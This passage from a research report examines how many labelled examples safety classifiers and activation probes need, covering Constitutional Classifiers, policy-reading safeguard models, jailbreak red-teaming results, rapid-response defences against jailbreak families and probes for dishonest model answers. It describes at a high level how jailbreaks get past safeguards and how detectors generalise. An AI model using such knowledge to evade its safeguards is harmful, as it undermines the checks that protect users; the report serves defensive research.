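| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |

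The 61 disagreement examples were about as useful as the whole set. The paper concludes that removing hard examples consistently helped, but the second row shows a slightly lower score than the first.

The stated group sizes don't match the stated totals. The disagreement and easy examples add up to 627 instead of 601, and adding the 76 hard examples gives 703 instead of 677. Both sums are 26 too high, so there may have been only 540 easy examples. This wouldn't affect the result for the 61 disagreement examples. It is harder to explain why the same model has an F1 of 0.87 here but 0.61 on the same task in the experiment on rewards. The test data or training settings may have differed.

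The paper also claims that the 61 examples make training 100 times more efficient than supervised fine-tuning. That figure appears to be the product of a gain of about ten times from reinforcement learning and about eleven times from the filtering (677 ÷ 61). The table compares only different sets of examples for reinforcement learning, so it supports only the gain from filtering.

A developer can find disagreements before anyone labels the examples, just by comparing the model's answers, and experts could then label only those examples. But the 61 came from 677 examples that Meta had already selected for quality, so a search of raw traffic may turn up a less useful set. Such a search would also miss violations that the model wrongly clears all six times. The main text doesn't give the number of violations in either set, so the 61 examples could contain anything from a few failures to several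 dozen.

### Generating examples from a written policy

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous for a developer to wait for examples from users. Anthropic faced this problem when it wanted to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from its Claude models. It was particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in an area.

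*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that learn from generated examples. The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate and paraphrase the examples or disguise them with known jailbreaks. The developers add ordinary conversations written by contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

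This method needs no labelled failures from real traffic, and developers can change the policy and generate new data when they see a new kind of attack. An early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak collection, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

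#### The value of harmless categories

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless categories, but with all the harmful examples and the same ordinary conversations. Including the harmless categories improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because the researchers compared classifiers at a fixed limit on false alarms. A classifier that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons request must use a high threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more attacks. The examples covered harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harms unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. Leaving out any of these three groups made the classifiers worse.

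Close cases remained difficult. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a set of very hard science questions. A developer who focuses only on collecting failures could easily end up with a classifier that experts in the subject can't use.

#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute, in which a probe reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month of testing on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Training the probe took about a quarter of the generated conversations, and adding more didn't improve it. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations, so other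 developers can't use this result as a target.

Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the new system and found one serious vulnerability. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This comparison alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

Even this approach probably used some real attacks in training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data, which implies that other red teamers' work was. The testing also required far more human effort than many developers of small classifiers could provide.

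### Models that read the policy

A developer can also skip training and give the policy directly to a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models designed for this. The user supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content violates the policy. To change the policy, the developer only has to edit its text, whereas a conventional classifier, which learns the policy from labelled examples, would need new labels and more training.

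OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from and with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool.

| Model | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat | All policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
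| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |

ToxicChat is a public collection of messages to a chatbot. In the last column, the model has to apply several policies to each text and get every one right. This is hard because a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

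The general-purpose model did nearly as well as the specialised ones on the two public datasets, so the original model already had much of the ability to apply a moderation policy. The extra training helped more when the models had to apply several policies.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering them for complex risks. It doesn't give comparison scores or name the categories, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

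The user's new policy needs no labels, but the model's earlier training did. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on other policy-labelling tasks, and built gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning, even though in some areas it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs it.

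*SafePro* (2026), an outside test of the safety of AI agents on professional work, gave a less favourable result. The average detection accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard was 50.5%, ranging from 30.3% for government work to 83.3% for the information sector. Qwen3Guard, another safeguard model, averaged 10.9%. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, caught 88.4% of unsafe instructions when asked to judge them using definitions of the safety categories. A suitable written policy may therefore matter as much as special training. A developer would still need labelled examples to check whether the model applies the policy well in a particular setting.

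### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe can learn from very few examples if the model already represents the relevant distinction, such as whether a request is dangerous or harmless. The probe then only has to find that representation.

#### Ten failures or fewer

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten failures to recognise either spam emails or dishonest answers from a language model. They trained one set of probes with equal numbers of failures and clean examples, and the other with 1,750 clean emails or 340 honest answers.

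For the five best types of probe, the extra clean examples raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 failures, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. Clean examples are easy to collect, so a developer with only a few failures should probably use many more clean examples than failures. The benefit was less certain when the researchers tested the email probes on text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.031.

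The researchers also used a language model to write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of failures this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many reduced performance, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The researchers also kept only examples that the model already answered correctly, to test the probe separately from the model's knowledge. Their results may therefore not extend to forms of misuse that the model fails to recognise.

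#### Adding a few examples from the place of use

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They began with generated examples and then added real ones. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used, 16 of them positive, improved performance. The generated data still helped when the researchers had 256 such examples.

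At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe without these additions caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. If such a probe were used to find failures with a prevalence of 0.04%, only about 1.7% of its flags would be correct. The tests were also easier than real traffic because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations. But the probe took about a million times less computation to run than the larger language models, so it is useful as a first filter, which is how Cunningham and colleagues used theirs.

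#### Where more examples stop helping

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured the performance of probes trained on 10 to 590 generated examples, half of them positive. The generator was given a description of the conversations the probe would be used on. With a 27-billion-parameter model, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably at 110 to 170 examples, and most probes for harmful replies at 110 to 350. Probes that checked whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

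Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80, of which 40 were failures, lowered AUC by only a few hundredths for the first two concepts but by up to 0.21 for the third. A single recommended number of failures would therefore have been more than enough for one probe and far too few for another.

Even with the smallest training sets, the experiment used a larger set of separate labelled examples to decide when to stop training each probe: 290 for harmful replies, 404 for instruction following and 1,908 for high-stakes situations. A developer with only 80 labelled examples in total couldn't copy this procedure and might get worse results.

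### When a few hundred labels are enough

Labels help a classifier learn what a category means and where its boundary lies. A large pretrained model can already recognise clickbait or threats fairly well, and a written policy can supply most of the definition. A few hundred labels may then be enough to settle the close cases, which is how both Google and Meta used them. If the model doesn't recognise a kind of failure, or the policy is vague, the classifier has to learn much more from the labels.

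OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels can beat a model given only the policy. Meta gave its model the policy and a few hundred labels to learn from, and it often matched models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Together, these findings suggest that a few hundred good labels can close much of the gap left by using the policy alone. The companies used different policies and tests, so nobody has shown this directly.

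When training needs so few labels, testing takes most of the labelling effort. On Google's harder task, the experts labelled only about 400 ads for training and testing combined. At a prevalence of 1%, a random test set would need 6,000 reviews to include 60 failures.

Most of these figures come from companies evaluating their own systems, often on private data. The Google, Anthropic and probe experiments didn't measure recall on a random sample of traffic, and Meta doesn't explain how it drew its test data. For a capable model and a clear policy, about 100 varied failures and at least as many near misses seem a reasonable starting point. That figure rests largely on Google's experiment, so a developer should check it by training on half the labels and then on all of them. If the second score is higher, more labels of the same kind will probably help, but a flat score doesn't rule out forms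 of failure missing from both halves.

| Method | Labelled examples for training | Failures among them | Main result | Other help, not in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for confusing pairs (Krause and Chang) | About 250 (harder task) and 400–450 (easier task) | About 100 and 160–180 | Kappa of 0.38 and 0.56, against 0.23 and 0.36 with 100,000 crowd labels | A huge unlabelled pool, a model to search it, and 150–250 test labels |
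| Reinforcement learning (Liu and colleagues) | 200–661, or 61 after filtering | No count in the main text | Often matched fine-tuning on tens of thousands; F1 of 0.88 with 61 and 0.87 with 677 | The policy text, judgements of the model's reasoning, and heavy computing |
| Examples generated from a policy (Sharma and colleagues) | None needed from real traffic | None needed from real traffic | Blocked over 95% of new jailbreak attempts | A large generated collection, contractors' conversations, and extensive red teaming |
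| Policy-reading model (OpenAI) | None for a new policy | None for a new policy | F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 data | Earlier training to apply policies, and costly reasoning on each message |
| Probe with very few failures (Tyagi and Heimersheim) | 341–350 (honesty) or 1,751–1,760 (spam) | 1–10 | AUC about 0.05 higher than with balanced training | A model that already knew the right answers |
| Probe with generated and real examples (McKenzie and colleagues) | 32 real examples added to generated ones | 16 of the real ones | Better ranking than with generated examples alone | The generated training set |
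| Probe with generated examples only (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*) | 110 to more than 590 before gains levelled off | Half | The number needed varied several-fold between concepts | A description of the test conversations, and 290–1,908 labelled examples for deciding when to stop |

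## Why some types of failure need more examples than others

With the same model and training method, one type of failure can need several times as many examples as another, as was the case for the probes trained on generated examples. Much of the difference probably comes from how many subtypes a failure type has, how well experts agree on what counts as that type, how much the pretrained model has already learned about it, and whether the people responsible try to avoid detection.

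### How many subtypes there are

Suppose one subtype makes up 55% of failures and nine others make up 5% each. If every failure is equally likely to be drawn, a sample of thirty has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of including none of a given rare subtype. On average, 1.9 of the nine rare subtypes will be missing, and these make up about 10% of failures.

Now suppose searchers are only a tenth as likely to find a failure if it belongs to one of the nine rare subtypes. For every 55 failures they find of the common subtype, they find on average 0.5 of each rare one, so each rare subtype makes up 0.84% of the failures they find (0.5 ÷ 59.5) instead of 5%.

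| Sample | Examples | Rare subtypes with no example | Share of failures in those subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30 | 1.9 of 9 | 10% |
| Focused | 30 | 7.0 of 9 | 35% |
| Focused | 100 | 3.9 of 9 | 19% |
| Focused | 182 | 1.9 of 9 | 10% |

The focused search needs about 182 examples to match thirty even ones, and a hundred are not enough. The general formula is

expected share of failures in unseen subtypes = Σ *s* × (1 − *q*)^*n*

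where *s* is a subtype's true share of failures, *q* is its share of the searchers' finds, *n* is the number of examples, and the sum covers every subtype. In an even sample, *q* equals *s*. Nobody knows these shares in advance, so a developer has to estimate them, for example from audit records.

One example of a subtype may not be enough for a classifier to learn it. If a classifier needs three examples of each subtype, thirty failures drawn uniformly at random will leave an average of 7.3 of the nine rare subtypes with too few, and a hundred will leave an average of 1.1.

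Failures spread over a long conversation or a series of actions by an AI agent can take many more forms than failures in a single message or action. If a misuse attempt has three steps and there are four ways to do each, there are 64 combinations. A classifier that can learn each step separately has only 12 step variants to learn, so it may need far fewer examples than one that has to see whole combinations.

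*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that models do worse on categories with few training examples, although it studied language models trained to refuse harmful requests rather than classifiers. After standard training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test requests from categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% for larger categories. Training in stages reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, so a better training method can make up for much of the shortage of examples.

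#### When a classifier recognises subtypes it has never seen

The formula gives the share of failures in subtypes missing from the training set, but a classifier may still catch some of those failures. Suppose its recall is 90% on subtypes it has seen. If recall on unseen subtypes is 20%, total recall will be 83% after thirty evenly drawn examples and 66% after thirty focused ones. If recall on unseen subtypes is 80%, the figures will be 89% and 87%, so the focused search does little harm.

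*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this by leaving whole risk topics out of a classifier's training. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, where it fell to 62.2%. A request to copy a protected text has little in common with a threat of violence, which may be why training on the other topics didn't prepare the classifier for it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five defences generalise to new versions of an attack. The researchers gave each defence between 1 and 25 successful examples from each of six families of jailbreaks. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per family for the defences to learn from. The researchers tested each defence on fresh attacks of the same form and on altered variants it had not seen. The table gives the results after one example per family, averaged over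 three AI systems.

| Defence | Fall in attack success, same form | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing safety classifier | 99.6% | 93.6% fall |
| Text patterns written by a language model | More than 93% | Clearly weaker than on the same form |
| Simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Smaller | Clearly weaker than on the same form |
| Showing the safety classifier the five most similar attacks | Smaller | Lost less than the two methods above |
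| Adding a protective reminder to the user's prompt | Smaller | Sometimes better than on the same form |

Fine-tuning also caused the smallest increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

The six observed attacks were a small part of the fine-tuned classifier's training data, which contained 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, nearly all generated, and as many harmless prompts. Adding the generated attacks reduced the average share of test attacks that succeeded from 12% to about 1.3%. Generated examples helped much more here than in the spam experiments, where large numbers of them made the probes worse, possibly because the test attacks also came from automated tools, so learning a machine's style was an advantage.

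Every defence had been given an example from every family, so the 93.6% figure applies to new variants of known attacks. Later work suggests that new families are harder. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a continually retrained detector with a monitor designed to isolate the part of a message that works as an attack. The monitor caught four times as many attacks of two previously unseen kinds as the detector did. The test had 2,800 prompts, but these combined only 56 attack strings with 50 harmful requests, so it covered less variety than its size suggests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the success rate of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, dropped by 20% to 60% on jailbreaks missing from its training.

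A developer can therefore use the formula as a warning about possible gaps, but should measure recall on subtypes held out of training before deciding how many more examples to collect.

### How well experts agree on the boundary

When experts disagree about borderline cases, each label carries less information. Suppose a classifier learns whether a policy forbids one kind of borderline message by following the majority of the labels. If each label is right 90% of the time, three labels are enough for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time. At 80% it takes seven labels, and at 60% about 65. These numbers assume that the experts make mistakes independently. If experts consistently read the policy differently, more labels will not resolve the disagreement, and someone has to rewrite the policy.

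Disagreement among experts also limits the score a classifier can reach. Google's experts agreed with each other slightly less on the harder of their two tasks, and the larger model's agreement with them was also lower on that task.

In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) compare seven categories of harmful content, using an Arabic language model they fine-tuned to sort prompts into them.

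| Category | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 4,592 | 0.987 |
| Hate speech | 943 | 0.923 |
| Harm to others | About 3,000 | 0.815 |

(The figure of 3,000 assumes that harm to others had the same share of the training set as of the test data, which was true of the other two categories.)

The classifier scored higher on hate speech than on harm to others, with about a third as many examples. It most often confused harm to others with self-harm, putting 28 prompts about harming others under self-harm and making the opposite mistake 27 times. Prompts in both categories mention injuries and weapons, and often differ only in who is meant to get hurt. The scores are probably too high, because the researchers used the same data to choose the final version of their model and to score it. On a separate blind test, the system's average F1 was 0.735 or 0.754, depending on the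 task.

A developer who only needs to separate harmful messages from clean ones can ignore many of these confusions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) found that existing safety classifiers could tell safe from unsafe text with up to 77% accuracy, but their average F1 for naming the right category ranged from about 0.01 to 0.40. Some of that gap may exist because the classifiers were trained on different lists of categories.

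Vague categories cause a more serious problem when they overlap with clean text. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) used a language model to sort text into toxic, spam, negative and benign, with examples in its prompt. The model did worst on "negative", the label it gave to more than half of the benign texts it misclassified. More detailed label definitions helped, and writing them takes less work than collecting more examples.

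#### Pairs that show where the boundary lies

Developers can also make each example more informative by pairing it with a near miss. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an editing program to change only the detail that made an unsafe image break the policy, such as replacing a cigarette in a child's hand with a pencil. They made 1,510 pairs, covering categories such as hate, weapons, self-harm and animal cruelty.

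They then trained a small probe for each category on the output of pretrained image models, using 2 to 32 labelled images per class. Adding the edited safe images improved both F1 and AUC on ordinary images held back from training. With so few examples, a probe can easily learn to detect an irrelevant feature, such as a classroom in the background, instead of the violation. Pairing a violating image with an edited safe version that has the same background makes this less likely.

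The count of 2 to 32 doesn't include the edited images or the work of making them. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of those that passed, so about one edit in five was usable. The method also needs a written explanation of why each original image is unsafe.

Eight general-purpose models were given the policy but no extra training. They were on average 3.3 percentage points less accurate on the pairs than on ordinary images, and none exceeded 76%. Their most common mistake was labelling both images in a pair as safe.

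### How much the pretrained model already knows

A pretrained model needs more labelled examples for the kinds of failure it learned less about in pretraining. Detecting hate speech in different languages is a good test of this, because the task stays roughly the same while the amount the model learned in pretraining varies.

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on 10 to 2,000 labelled posts in five languages. They drew ten random samples of each size. For some models, they first fine-tuned on 20,000 English posts that people had written to be difficult for classifiers. The next table gives average F1 for two approaches.

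| Language | Hateful posts per 200 labels | One-language model: 20, 200 and 2,000 labels | Multilingual model trained on English first: 20, 200 and 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83 | 0.50, 0.72, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.75, 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 63 | 0.46, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.72 |
| Hindi | 25 | 0.47, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 |
| Arabic | 45 | 0.48, 0.66, 0.72 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.70 |
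| Italian | 84 | 0.40, 0.73, 0.79 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.77 |

English training helped most when there were only 20 labels in the target language, and helped little or not at all once there were 2,000. In Portuguese, 100 labels after English training worked as well as 300 without it.

Röttger and colleagues describe the gains with the formula

F1 = β₀ + β₁ × ln(number of labels)

so every doubling adds the same amount. For the Spanish model without English training, a doubling adds about 5.5 percentage points. The formula fits well overall, but it probably overstates the value of the later labels. It implies equal gains from 20 to 200 labels and from 200 to 2,000, whereas the Spanish model gained 0.22 and then 0.12, and the Italian model gained 0.33 and then 0.06.

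More labels sometimes made a classifier worse on other data. Röttger and colleagues also used a separate set of test cases covering many kinds of hate against seven groups. As the number of Arabic labels rose from 20 to 2,000, the English-trained model's F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on posts from the same collection as the labels, but fell from 0.60 to 0.31 on the separate test. In Hindi, F1 on the separate test fell from 0.57 to 0.33. The Arabic posts were collected using keywords about hatred between Islamic sects, and the Hindi posts using trending hashtags about Covid and politics.

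The researchers attribute the fall to this narrow focus, but class balance may also have contributed. Of the Arabic posts, 22.5% were hateful, as were 12.3% of the Hindi posts, compared with about 70% of the separate test cases, judging by the score of a model that never flags anything. As with Google's crowd-trained models, a different threshold might have recovered part of the loss.

#### Newer models and more languages

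Larger models start with more knowledge, so extra examples usually add less. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) found that machine-labelled examples raised F1 by 10.6% for a model with one billion parameters but by only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. In *AfriHate* (2025), which covers African languages, putting five labelled examples in the prompt improved the larger open models by about 20 points, and using 10 or 20 added only about three more. In *SafeVision* (2025), an image classifier given examples of a new category did best with four and got worse with too many. In the last two studies, the model reads the examples before answering, so the numbers don't apply to fine-tuning.

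In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on hate speech data in 14 languages, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts. They trained it on each language separately, on all 14 together, and on groups of languages where training on one had improved results on the others in earlier tests.

| Language | Hateful training examples | F1, own language only | F1, all 14 languages | F1, selected group |
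|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4,731 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Turkish | 4,505 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Bengali | 4,504 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 4,503 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| German | 4,503 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Indonesian | 4,502 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| English | 4,500 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Urdu | 4,500 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| French | 3,739 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 2,470 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
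| Hindi | 2,222 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Malay | 1,701 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Korean | 1,520 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Persian | 1,002 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The model scored 0.79 on Bengali and 0.96 on English, with about 4,500 hateful examples in each language. It scored slightly higher on Persian than on Bengali, with less than a quarter as many hateful examples. The model's existing ability in each language may explain part of these differences, but the collections also differ in sources, dates and definitions of hate, so the table can't show how many examples a language needs.

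Examples from a related language can replace local ones. The model trained only on Urdu scored 0.85 on Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi, and models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the model trained on Persian. But pooling examples from all the languages lowered F1 by 0.12 to 0.16 in Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi. Bengali had as many examples as English, so being outnumbered by the larger languages doesn't fully explain its drop in F1.

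The selected groups raised F1 by an average of 0.03 according to the scores in the table, although the paper's text gives 0.056. Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups using results from the same test sets, so the reported gain is somewhat larger than a developer should expect with a new language.

### Whether people change their behaviour to avoid detection

For some failures, a training set loses value after the developer starts using it. Spammers and people who jailbreak AI systems can see what gets blocked and try something else. Someone who writes to a chatbot during a crisis usually has no reason to do this, so old examples of such messages should stay useful for longer.

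Suppose 80% of attacks take one form, of which a classifier catches 90%, and the rest take another form, of which it catches 20%. Its recall is 76%. If half of the people using the first form switch to the second, recall falls to 48%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who looks only at the caught attacks will also wrongly conclude that the first form is still more common, because most of those attacks will be of that form.

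New forms can also appear. If a fifth of the forms in use disappear each month and new ones replace them, 26% of the original forms will remain after six months. The developer then needs to keep collecting new examples, so the useful number is how many to collect per month.

Fast updates can reduce this number, as the results from one example per jailbreak family suggest, but someone still has to notice the first example. Peng and colleagues point out that their approach works best when a single failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to respond. It may be inadequate when one harmful answer could cause serious damage.

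AdaptiveGuard tries to speed up detection by looking for messages unlike its training data and updating itself when it finds one. An attack that resembles ordinary traffic would not trigger an update. *LiSA* (2026) argues that developers often can't retrain safeguards for AI agents, because failures are sparse and the only feedback is an occasional user report. Its method leaves the classifier unchanged and turns those reports into reusable guidance.

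*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* notes that training a shared model on a new threat can also make it worse at recognising older ones. The paper proposes a separate small classifier for each threat, with a router that sends each message to the relevant classifiers. Adding a threat then means training one new classifier and updating the router, which still has to recognise messages in the new category.

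## What earlier audits add, and how to estimate what they missed

A complete audit record contains the failures that reviewers found, the cases they confirmed as clean, and a note of where they looked and how hard. Each part can reduce the number of new labels a classifier needs. The record can also help a developer estimate how many failures the audit missed, which matters because missed failures are absent from both the training set and the test set.

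### Known failures as seeds

The first few failures take the most effort to find, so an old audit that already contains some can save a lot of work. Developers call these starting examples seeds.

Active learning is a poor substitute for seeds. People usually label the cases where the current model's predictions are least certain, but a model trained without any failures has no useful way to pick failures out. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) studied this problem for advertisers who wanted to keep their ads off web pages with content such as hate speech or pornography. Between one in 10,000 and one in ten million pages had such content, depending on the category. Even at one in 1,000, someone would have to label 30,000 pages to get 30 examples.

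The researchers compared active learning with what they call guided learning, in which people search for positive and clean examples in equal numbers. They used six collections of web pages and newsgroup posts, with 20 to 200 clean items for each positive one. Guided learning improved the ranking score (AUC) much faster. When they reduced the positives in one collection to one in 10,000 items, neither random selection nor active learning could reliably find any in 10,000 draws.

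Active learning could also stall after a good start. On the newsgroup posts, AUC rose quickly and then stayed level for many rounds. The model had classified whole groups of positive posts as clean with high confidence, so active learning didn't select them until it had used up the less certain posts.

Finding an example may cost more than labelling one. On the newsgroup posts, searching and active learning gave equal value for money when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. Attenberg and Provost had bought several hundred positive pages from outsourced workers, each at about twice the cost of labelling a page. At the eight-to-one cost, the best approach was to search first and switch to active learning when further searching brought little improvement. They switched after spending the equivalent of about 2,000 labels, or roughly 250 found examples.

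These searches were simulated, which may make guided learning look too good. The researchers drew examples at random from positives they had already labelled, so the simulated searchers didn't favour particular subtypes as real ones do. Attenberg and Provost warn that filters, such as lists of phrases, are worse because, in their experience, they bias the data heavily towards particular subtypes. The bias also affects the test data.

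#### How much one seed can save

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, shows with a simple example why a seed is so valuable. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the failures fill one unknown interval. If the interval is 0.001 wide, a developer may need about 1,000 labels to hit it. Given one failure, the developer can find each end of the interval by repeatedly labelling the midpoint between a known failure and a known clean case. About 11 labels per end are enough to get the total error below 0.001. In general, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error the developer will accept.

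If the failures fill several separate intervals, each interval may need its own seed. So a hundred failures from two subtypes may be little more useful as seeds than one failure from each subtype.

*Learning on the Border* takes a more favourable view of active learning, claiming that it can solve the imbalance problem because the examples it selects are more balanced than the data as a whole. This is compatible with Attenberg and Provost's results if the model already recognises some failures. OpenAI's active learning worked well even in rare categories, but it started with 6,000 public examples.

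#### Searching near known failures

A developer with a few labelled examples can search for similar cases. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2022) considers only the nearest neighbours of cases that already have labels, which avoids scanning billions of others. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which sorts attacks on language models into categories, used active learning to label 100 to 200 prompts per category. When a category was too rare for random sampling to provide the first examples, it sometimes used a search for prompts similar to a chosen text.

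Searching near seeds tends to find more of the same subtypes. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) describes a wider search that groups unlabelled adverts into clusters and chooses among them with a multi-armed bandit, which balances returning to productive clusters with trying others.

#### Seeds for rare failures of AI systems

Some recent work on AI systems also starts from known cases. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) extracted 144 misuse tasks from 34 official disclosures of violations. It then used a language model to add details, such as which app to use, and expand the tasks into 2,400 candidate tests for AI agents that operate phones. The tests are more varied than the original cases, but they start from kinds of misuse that had already been caught. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates tests from a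 description of a behaviour and can also use example transcripts.

Known cases can also help estimate how often a model will produce a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that some prompts lead to harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method, importance sampling, uses an altered model that produces such answers more often, then corrects for the difference. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. As with inverse-probability weighting, the estimate becomes unstable if the altered model rarely produces some form of failure that the original produces.

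According to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, two earlier methods need examples of the failure to build or guide the sampling, and these may be hard to get. Their method needs no examples. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. However, the models were small, and the events were simple ones that the researchers could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens (words or parts of words). Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of training a second one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

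Seeds are therefore useful for this task but not always necessary. None of the estimates measures how often users send these prompts, which a developer has to learn from traffic.

### What is lost when only the failures survive

Suppose an audit inspected 3,000 random messages from established accounts and found 30 failures, then inspected 100 random messages from new accounts and found 10. If the organisation kept only the 40 failures, established accounts would look three times as risky as new ones. Recording how many messages were inspected in each group shows that the failure rate was 1% for established accounts and 10% for new ones. Without those counts, the organisation would need to review another 3,100 messages to measure both rates with the same precision.

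The effort record also shows where more labels would help most. The estimate for new accounts rests on only 100 reviews, so 100 more there would help far more than 100 more among established accounts.

The 3,060 confirmed clean messages are also useful, though some are more useful than others. Ordinary clean messages are easy to replace because nearly all random traffic is clean. When failures are very rare, Attenberg and Provost suggest presuming that random cases are clean, which would halve the effort of guided learning.

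Near misses, which reviewers suspected and then cleared, are much harder to replace because random traffic contains few of them. A focused audit may have collected hundreds as a by-product, and an organisation that discards them loses some of the best examples for reducing false alarms.

### Estimating the remainder from two audits

If two audits searched the same population, we can estimate what both missed from the overlap in their findings. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

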